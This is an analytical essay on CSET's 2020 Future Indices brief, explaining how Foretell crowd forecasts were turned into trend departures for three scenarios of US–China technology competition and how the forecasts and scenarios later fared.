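# CSET's Future Indices: linking Foretell crowd forecasts to scenarios of US–China technology competition

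## The Foretell project and its three scenarios for 2025

*Future Indices* (2020), by Michael Page, Catherine Aiken and Dewey Murdick, is an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In policy analysis, experts' descriptions of the world five years ahead tend to contradict one another, and most are too vague to check. To address this, Page and colleagues suggested working out which measurable trends should come before the future an expert describes, asking a large group of people to forecast those trends, and looking for places where the group expected a break with the past. They tried the idea on three scenarios for 2025, all about US–China tensions and the fortunes of the American artificial intelligence (AI) industry.

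The forecasts came from Foretell, a website that CSET opened as a pilot project in June 2020 and ran until a University of Maryland programme, INFER (2022), replaced it. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Jason Matheny, who led the centre, had earlier directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence community, and Murdick had been a programme manager there. IARPA had also funded the forecasting tournament whose results Foretell's designers built on.

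CSET's launch notice, *Introducing Foretell* (2020), defines three terms. A scenario is a picture of some part of the world three to seven years ahead. A predictor is a development, described in plain words, that signals movement toward a scenario, such as "increasing U.S.-China tensions". A metric captures part of a predictor and can be counted over the next three to 18 months, such as the total of US–China imports and exports by the end of 2020. Every question on Foretell was a metric, so the forecasters did not have to judge how likely a scenario was or whether trade is a good sign of tension. Subject specialists at CSET and elsewhere made the links between metrics, predictors and scenarios when they proposed a scenario and its predictors.

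About 1,000 people had registered as forecasters by October 2020, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, published that November, Pineda (2020) counted just over 500 people with accuracy scores, on 20 questions. Pineda worked for Cultivate Labs, the company that built the site. She interviewed several people near the top of the ranking, none of them a specialist in the subjects of the questions: a former academic with a doctorate in political science, a master's student in computer science, a doctoral student at a Chinese university, and Nuño Sempere, a programmer and hobbyist forecaster in Austria who led the ranking at the time.

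### What crowd forecasting can do

Crowd forecasting combines many people's numerical estimates of the same future event into one. People who judge independently tend to err in different directions, so much of the error cancels out. The best-known evidence that this works for world politics comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which IARPA launched in 2010. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes ACE's four tournaments, held from 2011 to 2015, in which five university teams competed on questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

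Each forecast received a Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the other as 0. A perfect score is 0. Someone who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60 percent chance of still being Syria's president at the end of 2016, and a 40 percent chance of having lost office, would score (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32 if he stayed and 0.72 if he lost office. (Mellers and colleagues give 0.16 and 0.36, which include only one of the two squares in each sum.)

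The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that the project beat the unweighted average of a benchmark group by about 70 percent. Mellers and colleagues estimated that their algorithm beat a simple mean by up to 60 percent. Both figures are comparisons with a plain crowd average, and the project did much more than average forecasts. It trained people in probabilistic reasoning, had them work in teams, grouped the top 2 percent into elite teams, gave more weight to forecasters with good records, and moved the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 percent, so that an average of 70 percent might become 90. Foretell was only a few months old, and Pineda conceded that it was far from being able to identify such an elite. ACE is therefore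 strong evidence that a well-run crowd can forecast near-term events, but weaker evidence about Foretell's crowd.

### Precise questions and large ones

The ACE questions concerned events between one month and one year away. But Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) report in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *A Better Crystal Ball* that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years ahead, which is about the time from 2020 to 2025.

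Better forecasters would not solve the other problem, which is that questions precise enough to score are too narrow to tell policymakers what they want to know. A question that can be scored must pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test: a person who could see the future must be able to answer it without asking what it means. A clairvoyant could say whether someone will marry Jane Smith within a year, but would have to ask what counts as falling in love. Forecasters can estimate the probability that a skirmish with the Chinese navy in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by 31 December. Policymakers want to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, and nobody can define an interest or a threat precisely enough to score the answer. Page and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Tetlock, Mellers and Peter Scoblic that "the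 specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions".

Scenario planning has the opposite fault. Planners typically choose two large uncertainties, take the extreme values of each, and describe the four resulting worlds, claiming only that each is plausible. A policymaker who doesn't know which world is most likely may find it nearly impossible to act. The stories can also mislead, because people mistake vivid detail for likelihood. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of someone who thinks a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

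Tetlock's remedy was to ask short-term questions in clusters. He was already proposing this in a 2015 class whose transcript Edge (2015) published, and he set it out again in a 2017 paper for IARPA, from which Page and colleagues take their statement of the method. Each question in a cluster is precise enough to score, and the answers together bear on something that is not. Scoblic and Tetlock work through a case that uses four scenarios for China in 2050 from RAND, the research organisation. A cluster for the one named "Triumphant China" might include these:

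- whether China will control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020
- whether Chinese growth will exceed ten percent in 2023
- when China's global television network will have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America

If forecasters raised the chance of a Chinese takeover of the island from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy would want to know at once, but that change alone should hardly affect the argument over China's long-term rise. The argument should shift if the forecasts on all the questions move in the same direction. As the questions are resolved, analysts revise the scenarios and write new clusters of questions. Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be varied, so that one misleading indicator cannot determine the conclusion. They also want each question to have diagnostic value, which often means choosing questions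 whose answers could count against the scenario.

Page and colleagues describe Foretell's procedure as a simplified version of this. They kept the idea of several measurable questions behind each scenario, and summarised the answers by how far the crowd's forecasts departed from past trends (the trend departure). They did not estimate diagnostic value, so each predictor has only a direction. Rising US–China tensions, for example, count towards one scenario and against another, but the brief contains no figure for how much they should shift belief in either.

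### Three worlds and an empty cell

The scenarios date from June 2020, when *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) described them at greater length than the brief does. The two uncertainties were whether US–China tensions would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would boom or decline.

In Domestic & Securitized, tensions rise and the industry declines. The world economy worsens through 2021 and does not recover. Clashes occur in the South China Sea, and the American and Chinese economies separate almost completely. Fewer skilled people move between countries, and governments and firms pull back from global supply chains in strategic industries such as semiconductors. Large companies with the money to survive the slump dominate American technology. Private funding for start-ups and basic AI research dries up while defence funding grows, and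 research becomes more secretive, partly because defence grants restrict publication. The public comes to favour security over privacy.

Virtually Integrated is the hopeful scenario. The economy rebounds after a rough 2020, and commercial interests in free trade and stability outweigh rivalry. Technology companies that began hiring remote staff to get through the pandemic keep doing so even after migration recovers, and end up with global workforces. People who got used to automation in that period want more of it, in health screening, driverless cars and factory robots, and private investors invest heavily.

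The Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario combines US–China rivalry with a technology boom. Defence budgets rise in both countries, there are again clashes in the South China Sea, and the technology industry grows on the same demand for automation. This causes conflict within the United States between officials, who worry about research security, supply chains and technology transfer, and industry, which wants foreign talent and free trade. Technology firms gain more control over AI and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and more boldly resist restrictions on whom they may hire and where they may sell. Privacy versus security becomes a partisan issue, divisive enough to reshape the parties.

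Page and colleagues point out that the three scenarios call for different policies. For example, export controls have a different role when the industry is spread across borders, and a remote workforce changes what immigration policy can do. A government can try to prepare for all three, but this has downsides that are easier to avoid if one scenario becomes much more probable than the others.

The remaining combination, in which tensions ease and the AI industry declines, has no name or description. Page and colleagues write that they consulted experts and judged it unlikely. Aiken and Page had given a different reason in June. They argued that if the industry shrank without a recession or a rise in tensions, the most likely cause would be an "AI winter", a period in which AI activity falls sharply, and that AI would then be less central to technology and security.

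Neither reason is wholly convincing. The June one explains why a think tank concerned with AI and security would find such a world less interesting, but a policymaker would still want warning of it, if only to avoid planning for a boom. As for unlikelihood, the forecasts were meant to show which scenario was becoming more likely, and they could not do this for a world that had been ruled out beforehand. If the crowd had expected tensions to ease and commercial AI investment to fall, the first forecast would have favoured Virtually Integrated and the second Domestic & Securitized, and no scenario would have fitted both. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* reports that practitioners read the two-by-two grid in significantly different ways, so there is some room for disagreement about the technique. Still, the cell was left empty because of an unquantified expert opinion, which is the kind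 of judgement Foretell was supposed to improve on.

An AI winter was not hard to measure either. Six weeks after the scenarios appeared, *The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field* (Hwang, 2020) made it a separate Foretell scenario. Hwang's predictors were a fall in AI research, in contact between researchers and in hiring, and he already had metrics for two of them: the number of AI publications and the number of job postings in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Hwang, who was also at CSET, thought that the pandemic's damage to the world economy might cause the winter, whereas Aiken and Page had considered a winter only in the absence of a general downturn. Hwang's version does not depend on US–China relations, so it could accompany rising tensions, as in Domestic & Securitized, or falling ones. A slump combined with falling tensions would land in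 the empty cell, a route that Aiken and Page do not discuss. It may well have been improbable in the summer of 2020, but surely because tensions were unlikely to ease, not because a slump was unlikely.

### From scenarios to predictors

In June, Aiken and Page listed seven predictors for Domestic & Securitized and eight for each of the other two scenarios. The October brief uses five predictors, measured by 11 metrics. The table shows which way the authors expected each predictor to move if the world were heading toward each scenario.

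| Predictor | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | Up | Down | Up |
| Defense Department investment in AI research and development | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial investment in AI research and development | Down | Up | Up |
| Skilled-labour migration | Down | Up | Not a predictor |
| Remote work in the technology industry | Stable or down | Up | Not a predictor |

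The rows for tensions and defence investment are identical. Forecasts of either can help distinguish Virtually Integrated from the other scenarios, but not Domestic & Securitized from Tense Economic-Security Balance, however large a rise the crowd expects. Commercial investment is the only predictor that moves in opposite directions in those two scenarios. Migration and remote work help somewhat, since a fall in both would fit Domestic & Securitized, but Tense Economic-Security Balance is compatible with any change in them.

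Domestic disputes should have distinguished Tense Economic-Security Balance from the other scenarios, but they proved hard to measure. Three of its predictors had no metric in June, only a note inviting suggestions: growing public interest in automation (also a predictor of Virtually Integrated), growing contention over the openness of research, and growing contention over skilled migration and international supply chains. Tension between the defence establishment and the technology industry had one metric, antitrust actions, with another on defence contracts to follow. The metric for the privacy debate was a count of news articles. None of these predictors is among the five in the brief, though Page and colleagues promised questions on defence–industry tensions and globalisation. Without these predictors, Tense Economic-Security Balance has none of its own, since it shares rising tensions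 and defence investment with Domestic & Securitized, and rising commercial investment with Virtually Integrated.

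## How a crowd forecast becomes evidence for a scenario

Page and colleagues calculated a trend departure for each metric and averaged the results within each predictor. The conclusion depends heavily on which metrics they included and the level at which they stopped averaging.

### Choosing the metrics

The method compares each forecast with a continuation of the metric's past trend, so it needs metrics with a numerical history. In June, Aiken and Page listed trade bans on particular companies, a trade truce and territorial conflicts among their metrics for US–China tensions. None of these appears in the October calculation, presumably because the questions had yes-or-no answers. For example, whether Chinese forces will fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea is a good question about tensions, but it has no past trend to compare the forecast with.

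That left four metrics for tensions:

- the value of US–China trade in goods
- the share of O visas, which go to people of extraordinary ability and to their assistants and families, that Chinese nationals receive
- the share of Americans who tell the pollster Pew that they view China unfavourably
- the number of times Japan's air force responds to Chinese military aircraft

The Japanese figure measures US–China tensions only indirectly. The question page, *How many times will the Japanese Air Force respond to threats* (2020), survives in the archive of Foretell's last successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On it, CSET told forecasters that Chinese incursions reflect China–Japan tensions and the aggressiveness of China's foreign policy. CSET also noted that a spike in 2016 coincided with Japan's plan to revise its constitution.

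CSET chose the visa metric more carefully. Page (2020), in *Forecasting the Election's Effect on "Extraordinary" Chinese Talent in the United States*, suspected that both the pandemic and US–China tensions were reducing the number of visas. The total number of O visas fell from 31,831 in fiscal year 2019 to 16,034 in 2020, and those for Chinese nationals fell from 1,758 to 688. To isolate the effect of tensions, CSET asked about the Chinese share, which had dropped from 5.5 to 4.3 percent. This works as long as the pandemic disrupted visas in China about as much as it did elsewhere. CSET didn't correct for the pandemic in its trade metric, although it told forecasters that the pandemic had reduced trade too. China's share of total US trade would have been a better metric for the same reason.

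The metrics for commercial investment in AI research are the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, the funds raised by private US technology companies, and the number of US job postings that require machine learning skills. None of them measures research spending, and the first includes all of Amazon's sales. The defence metrics are more direct. According to *csetforetell questions*, a 2021 snapshot of the site's question texts, they counted a Defense Department grant if its abstract mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and a contract if it carried a research and development code and the data service Bloomberg Government placed it in its AI market.

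### From a forecast to a trend departure

Page and colleagues made each historical projection with an algorithm they call AAA exponential smoothing. Exponential smoothing estimates where a series now stands by averaging its past values, giving less weight to a value the older it is. The three As mean that the algorithm adds together an error, a trend and a seasonal pattern, where other versions multiply some of them. For yearly data, which have no seasons, this comes down to two running estimates, a level ℓ and a slope b. The algorithm updates both whenever a new value y arrives:

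ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, determine how quickly the estimates respond to new data. The projection for h years ahead is ℓ + hb, a straight line. Although US–China trade fell by 15 percent in 2019, the figures in the brief imply projections of $622 billion for 2020 and $647 billion for 2021, a growth of about $25 billion a year.

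Forecasters saw the same history and divided their probability among several ranges of values, from which CSET derived an average. They also had newer information. The trade question, archived as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020), opened on 28 September 2020. In it, CSET told forecasters that trade had reached $332 billion in the first eight months of the year, a pace of $498 billion for the whole year, and that the graph left these months out. The crowd forecast $491 billion for 2020. Much of the gap between the crowd forecast and the projection may therefore come from eight months of data that the projection did not use, rather than from foresight.

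In a 2021 follow-up, CSET wrote out the formula for the trend departure:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) ÷ size of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

The confidence interval is the range in which the algorithm expects the value to fall 95 percent of the time. Dividing by it puts steady and erratic metrics on one scale, since a small surprise in a steady series may mean as much as a large one in an erratic series. For trade in 2021, the crowd forecast was $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion:

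(505 − 647) ÷ 156 = −0.9

The same calculation works for a past year, with the actual value in place of the forecast. Trade in 2019 was $560 billion, $109 billion below the projection, and the interval was $71 billion, so the trend departure was −109 ÷ 71 = −1.5. Page and colleagues drop the minus sign for trade in their results, because falling trade counts as evidence of rising tensions.

The shortfall the crowd expected for 2021 has a smaller score than the 2019 shortfall, even though it is larger in dollars. Page and colleagues explain that the unusual 2019 value made the historical data less regular, which widened the interval. Forecasting a year further ahead also widens it, but not by much, since CSET later gave an interval of $151 billion for 2020. With the old interval of $71 billion, the 2021 forecast would have scored 2.0. The measure therefore becomes less sensitive just after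 a shock, which is a drawback if it is meant to give warning.

### Full width or half width?

Neither Page and colleagues nor CSET, in the follow-up, says whether the "size" of the interval is its full width or half of that, the distance from the projection to either bound. If the divisor is the half width, a score of 1 is exactly on the edge of the interval, and the trade forecast for 2021 is just inside it. If the divisor is the full width, the edge is at 0.5 and the forecast is far outside. Assuming normally distributed errors, a departure at least that large in either direction would occur about once in 13 cases on the first reading and less than once in 2,000 on the second.

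Two details suggest that CSET divided by the half width. The label "AAA" also appears in Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS function*, the help page for Excel's smoothing function. Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS.CONFINT function* says the companion function for confidence intervals returns a "radius" around the projected value, which is half the width. If CSET used Excel and divided by that radius, it divided by the half width. The categories in the follow-up also suggest this. CSET counted anything below 30 percent of the interval as no departure and anything above 100 percent as a large one. If CSET used the half width, "large" simply means outside the interval, whereas with the full width a value could be well outside and still count as moderate. But CSET calls these cut-offs arbitrary, so they are weak evidence.

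The answer would double or halve every score alike, so it cannot change which metric departs most from its trend or which scenario ranks first. It does matter when an analyst uses the score as Page and colleagues intend, to decide when to stop and reconsider.

### The October 2020 results

The table shows the trend departures reported in the brief. A positive figure means the crowd expected the metric to end up further in the stated direction than its past trend would take it.

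| Predictor | Metric | Trend departure | Average for predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing US–China tensions | Decreasing US–China trade | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| | Decreasing Chinese share of O visas | 1.1 | |
| | Increasing unfavourable views of China | 0.5 | |
| | Increasing Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | |
| Increasing Defense Department investment in AI research | Increasing AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
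| | Increasing AI grants | 0 | |
| Increasing commercial investment in AI research | Increasing revenue of large technology companies | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| | Increasing fundraising by private technology companies | 0.3 | |
| | Increasing machine learning job postings | 0 | |
| Increasing skilled-labour migration | Increasing H-1B (skilled worker) visas at large technology companies | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Increasing remote work in technology | Increasing remote software engineering jobs | 5.2 | 5.2 |

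The score for tensions is a simple average, (0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.6. Page and colleagues also calculate a weighted score for an analyst who thinks trade especially important and the Japanese figure unimportant. With weights of 50 percent for trade, 10 percent for the incursions and 20 percent for each of the others, the score rises to 0.8. They had two questions on visas, one for each possible winner of the November election, and do not explain how they arrived at a single figure. A week after the brief came out, Page reported that the crowd expected a Chinese share of 3.5 percent if Donald Trump won and 4.5 percent if Joe Biden did.

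Page and colleagues concluded from these results that Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance were in a "close battle". The crowd expected both tensions and defence investment to exceed their trends, which fits these two scenarios and counts against Virtually Integrated. The small positive score for commercial investment slightly favoured Tense Economic-Security Balance.

This reading uses only three of the five predictors. It leaves out migration, which hardly matters, and remote work, which favours the Virtually Integrated scenario and has a score more than eight times that of tensions.

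### Averaging up to the scenarios

Page and colleagues say that one could in principle average the predictors to find out which scenario the crowd thinks is approaching. They declined to do so until they had more metrics and predictors, on the grounds that a second round of averaging would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. The figures below are therefore not theirs. They come from applying the brief's own method one level higher, with a departure counted as positive if it goes the way the scenario requires and as negative if it goes the other way. For Domestic & Securitized, which requires commercial investment and migration to fall and remote work not to rise, the sum is

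(0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 5.2) ÷ 5 = −0.9

Tense Economic-Security Balance has only three of the predictors, so its average is over three.

| Method | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of predictors | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Average of predictors without remote work | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Average of metrics, equally weighted | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
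| Median of predictors | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

With all five predictors, the scenario that Page and colleagues thought the world was moving away from comes first, but only because of remote work. Without that predictor, or with a median, which limits the influence of extreme values, the result is close again, as they reported. If each metric has equal weight, Tense Economic-Security Balance leads and Domestic & Securitized comes last. The first two columns always mirror each other because the expectations for every predictor are opposite in those two scenarios.

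Remote work has so much influence partly because it has only one metric. In an average of five predictors, that metric has a weight of 20 percent, while trade, as one of four metrics for tensions, has 5 percent. The other reason is the pandemic. *Tech Jobs are Going Remote; UK Leads the Way* (Page, 2020) reported that the share of software engineering postings that allowed remote work rose from 2.6 to 5.1 percent between the first and second quarters of 2020. Virtually Integrated comes first if remote work scores above about 2.6, and its score was 5.2. But in CSET's 2021 follow-up, the crowd's departure for remote software jobs was only 1.7, which would have put Tense Economic-Security Balance first.

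CSET eventually voided the question behind the 5.2 figure because the question's graph gave the share for the third quarter of 2020 as 11.6 percent when it was really 8.4, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings between January 1 and March* (2020). The mistake probably did not affect the brief, because CSET announced the wrong figure on 20 October and the brief had come out the day before, judging by the preview in Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020).

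Page and colleagues defended their technical choices by writing that they were interested only in big changes, which should not depend on debatable details. This is persuasive for single metrics. Remote work would stand out under any sensible algorithm, and it was a real change that an analyst in 2020 needed to notice. But the argument fails for scenarios, because their order depends on whether one averages metrics or predictors. Page and colleagues were right not to publish scenario scores. Yet in their summary they call the two scenarios with rising tensions "most likely", which is also a way of combining the predictors. It gives remote work no weight, and they do not explain why.

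### From departures to probabilities

More metrics would make the averages steadier without turning them into probabilities. To obtain the probability of a scenario from a single metric, an analyst would need to calculate

P(scenario) = Σ P(range i) × P(scenario | range i)

where the sum is over the possible ranges of the metric's value. The crowd supplies the first factor, since forecasters assign a probability to each range. The second factor is how probable the scenario would be if the value fell in that range. It depends on the diagnostic value that the brief leaves out, which means on how likely such a result is on the way to each scenario.

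As an invented example, suppose analysts thought a big jump in remote work had an 80 percent chance on the way to Virtually Integrated and a 70 percent chance on the way to Domestic & Securitized, because the pandemic was keeping people at home in either case. Seeing the jump should multiply the odds in favour of Virtually Integrated over Domestic & Securitized by only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.1. Suppose they also thought weak trade had a 60 percent chance on the way to Domestic & Securitized and a 20 percent chance on the way to Virtually Integrated. Seeing weak trade should triple the odds in favour of Domestic & Securitized. A trend departure of 0.9 could therefore be much stronger evidence than one of 5.2.

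A departure from trend is also a poor guide to a metric's level, or even to whether it is rising. The scenarios describe a world in which the AI industry booms or declines, but an industry that keeps growing at its usual rapid pace scores zero. The brief's labels can mislead. It gives "decreasing" trade a score of 0.9, although the crowd expected trade to grow from $491 billion in 2020 to $505 billion in 2021. It also scores unfavourable views of China as an increase of 0.5, although CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*, published soon after the brief, reported that the crowd expected them to stay at about 73 percent through 2021. The trend projection was probably lower because it included 2005 to 2018, when the share was between 40 and 47 percent.

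Another weakness of averaging is that metrics can move together. The pandemic reduced trade, disrupted visas and pushed software jobs out of the office. An average counts these changes as separate pieces of evidence, although the pandemic partly caused all three. An analyst who wanted probabilities would have to judge how likely the whole combination was under each scenario, which is much harder than judging each metric separately.

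Page and colleagues called their results preliminary and illustrative, advised readers to combine them with conventional analysis, and published the data and the model so that others could improve on their choices. They also planned to study the full distribution of the crowd's probabilities, which the formula above would require.

### Intended uses and the risk of manipulation

Neither of the two uses CSET proposed requires a ranking of scenarios. One is to locate disagreement. Analysts who argue about export controls might find that they disagree about something narrower, such as how a control would affect American semiconductor manufacturers, and a forecast can inform that narrower question. For this purpose, the forecast questions should come from the people who disagree, and in a later study CSET drew them from interviews with experts and policymakers.

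The other use is as a warning system. Two policymakers may disagree about whether the world is heading toward Domestic & Securitized but agree about what to do if it is. If CSET continually monitored dozens of metrics, a large departure in any of them could prompt both to reassess where the world is heading. This requires a threshold for a large departure, but no weights or averages. The threshold depends on whether the departure is divided by the full or the half width of the interval.

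Both uses assume that forecasters act in good faith. Page and colleagues acknowledged that people might skew their forecasts to promote a policy, but they thought this risk was best dealt with in concrete cases and did not outweigh the possible benefits. On the trade question, 69 people had made forecasts by the time it closed. If seven of them had conspired to lower their estimates by $100 billion each, a simple average would have fallen by about $10 billion, which changes the trend departure by less than 0.1. A small group could therefore have little effect on a question like this one. The analysts who choose the metrics and weights have far more influence over the result, even when they act in good faith.

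## How the forecasts and the scenarios turned out

CSET tested whether the crowd beat the historical projections in March 2021. That test didn't measure whether 2025 came to resemble one of the scenarios, and a scenario could have come true even if the forecasts gave no reason to expect it. Neither CSET nor anyone else seems to have published a retrospective on the three scenarios, so comparing them with 2025 has to start from data on trade, spending and migration.

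### Sixteen resolved questions

CSET took the 16 resolved questions on Foretell that had a numerical history. For each it calculated two trend departures, one for the crowd's mean forecast and one for the actual value. The projection error is the size of the actual departure, and the crowd error is the difference between the two departures. In CSET's example, US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion, the actual value $560 billion and the confidence interval $151 billion:

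projection error = |560 − 635| ÷ 151 = 0.5

crowd error = |560 − 510| ÷ 151 = 0.3

The crowd or the projection won a question by having the smaller error, but CSET counted errors less than 0.1 apart as a tie. The crowd won nine questions and the projection won two, with five ties. The mean error was 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the projection.

| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast departure | Closer |
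|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software engineering jobs | 1.6 | 1.7 | Crowd |
| O-1 visas to Chinese nationals | −1.5 | −0.7 | Crowd |
| News articles on privacy and security | 1.0 | 0.7 | Crowd |
| Ratio of AI publications to job postings | −0.9 | −0.5 | Crowd |
| Unfavourable American views of China | 0.6 | 0.4 | Crowd |
| US–China trade | −0.5 | −0.8 | Crowd |
| Negative coverage of facial recognition | −0.5 | 0.1 | Tie |
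| Defense Department AI grants | −0.3 | 0.0 | Tie |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | −0.4 | 0.0 | Tie |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | Crowd |
| Funding for private technology companies | −0.3 | 0.2 | Projection |
| Defense Department AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | Crowd |
| Jobs requiring machine learning skills | −0.2 | −0.2 | Crowd |
| Revenue of large technology companies | −0.1 | −0.1 | Tie |
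| Funding for start-ups | 0.0 | 0.1 | Tie |
| Computer vision's share of papers | 0.0 | −0.2 | Projection |

Without remote jobs, the largest departure, the crowd's mean error is still lower than the projection's, at about 0.28 versus 0.47. CSET called the difference significant but reported no statistical test. If the crowd and the projection were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as nine to two would still occur about once in 15 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent, when the pandemic affected many of them at once.

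CSET itself gave three reasons for caution: the sample was small, the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and some questions stayed open after the period they covered had begun. Where this last risk seemed high, CSET recalculated the crowd forecast as of an earlier date and found no material difference. The projection was also easy to beat. Simply extending the pace of trade from the first eight months of 2020 gives $498 billion, an error of 0.4, which is smaller than the projection's error and close to the crowd's.

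The results in the table are more encouraging for the warning system that Page and colleagues had in mind. The crowd forecast a departure of at least 0.3, CSET's minimum for counting one, on eight metrics. All eight departed from trend in the direction it expected, so it raised no false alarms in this small sample. It missed four other departures, a third of the total. Two of those were about facial recognition, where both funding and negative coverage fell below trend.

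### Two versions of the analysis

The figures above come from the forecasting platform. On CSET's website, the same analysis gives mean errors of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projection (0.55 further down the page), with eight wins for the crowd and three for the projection. The most important difference is in Defense Department spending on AI. According to the website, the crowd wrongly expected spending on contracts and grants to be well above the projection, but both came in below it. In the platform's table, contracts ended up above the projection, roughly where the crowd had put them.

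Rising defence investment in AI was half of the brief's headline. If the website is right, the crowd got the direction of the main defence metric wrong.

The platform's version is probably the later one, although neither mentions a revision. CSET's blog index dates the analysis to 23 March 2021, and Sempere (2021) mentioned its result in *Forecasting Newsletter* on 1 April, but the contracts question did not resolve until 26 April (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research*, 2020). The original analysis must therefore have used a provisional figure, which was likely to be too low because federal contract data can be delayed. When CSET repeated the question for 2021, it warned of a delay of up to 90 days (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research*, 2021).

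The final answer also agrees with the platform. Spending was between $400 million and $500 million, the range the crowd had considered most likely, at 35 percent. The crowd's average forecast, calculated from the midpoint of each range, was about $440 million, so its error must have been small. A change to this one metric would explain all the differences. If contracts had come in about 0.6 below the projection instead of 0.4 above it, the platform's other figures would give eight crowd wins to three and mean errors of 0.34 and 0.55.

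Even the corrected figure gives the headline little support. With contracts at 0.4 and grants at −0.3, the defence predictor averages about 0.05, which is essentially no departure. The grants metric could barely show a fall. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021) reports a mean crowd forecast of $94.6 million and an actual value of $41.3 million, but this shortfall scored only −0.3. The interval must have been around $180 million, so even if the Pentagon had awarded no AI grants, the score would have been about −0.5.

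CSET could not track defence spending any further. It voided both questions for 2021, the one on contracts because it had lost access to the Bloomberg Government data and the one on grants because the supplier had filled in past data.

### The brief's own questions

Many of the 16 questions covered only the second half of 2020, but several forecasts in the brief extended into 2021. The table shows the outcomes recorded in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive and the crowd's final probability for the range each outcome fell in. The figures for H-1B visas and remote jobs come from related questions that covered a later period than those in the brief.

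| Metric and period | Outcome | Crowd's probability |
|---|---|---|
| US–China trade, 2021 | More than $640 billion | 9% |
| Chinese share of O visas, fiscal year 2021 | Less than 2% | 9% |
| Unfavourable views of China, 2021 | 73–80% | 35% |
| Japanese responses to Chinese aircraft, fiscal year 2020 | Fewer than 675 | 81% |
| Defense Department AI contracts, second half of 2020 | $400–500 million | 35% |
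| Revenue of five large technology companies, first half of 2021 | More than $590 billion | 18% |
| Funds raised by private technology companies, second half of 2020 | $40–60 billion | 21% |
| Machine learning job postings, first quarter of 2021 | More than 54,000 | 11% |
| New H-1B approvals at the same five companies, fiscal year 2021 | 10,000–12,500 | 12% |
| Remote share of software engineering postings, third quarter of 2021 | 9.5–12% | 20% |

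Each question had five ranges, so someone with no opinion could have given each a 20 percent chance and received a Brier score of 0.80 (lower is better). The crowd averaged 0.81 over these ten questions, or 0.90 without the Japanese question, which stayed open until the period was over.

This scoring is harsh on the crowd, because a near miss counts the same as a distant one under the Brier score and CSET had chosen ranges that already reflected what was plausible. The crowd could also score poorly and still come closer than the projection, as it did on visas and technology revenue. But trade, revenue, machine learning job postings, H-1B approvals and remote work all came in above the range that the crowd thought most likely. It underestimated the recovery from the pandemic, which led to errors on half the questions.

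There were 60,006 machine learning postings, up from 39,364 two quarters earlier, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many postings for U.S. jobs requiring machine learning skills* (2020). Forecasters could read in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many new H-1B visa applications* (2020) that the five companies had received 4,650 H-1B approvals in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2020. The crowd put more than half its probability on 7,500 or fewer for all of the next year.

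CSET used trade to illustrate the crowd's success in 2020, but the crowd's trade forecast for 2021 was much too low. The total exceeded $640 billion, compared with a projection of $647 billion and a crowd forecast of $505 billion in the brief. The straight-line projection was far more accurate, even though it ignored the pandemic, which the forecasters had taken into account.

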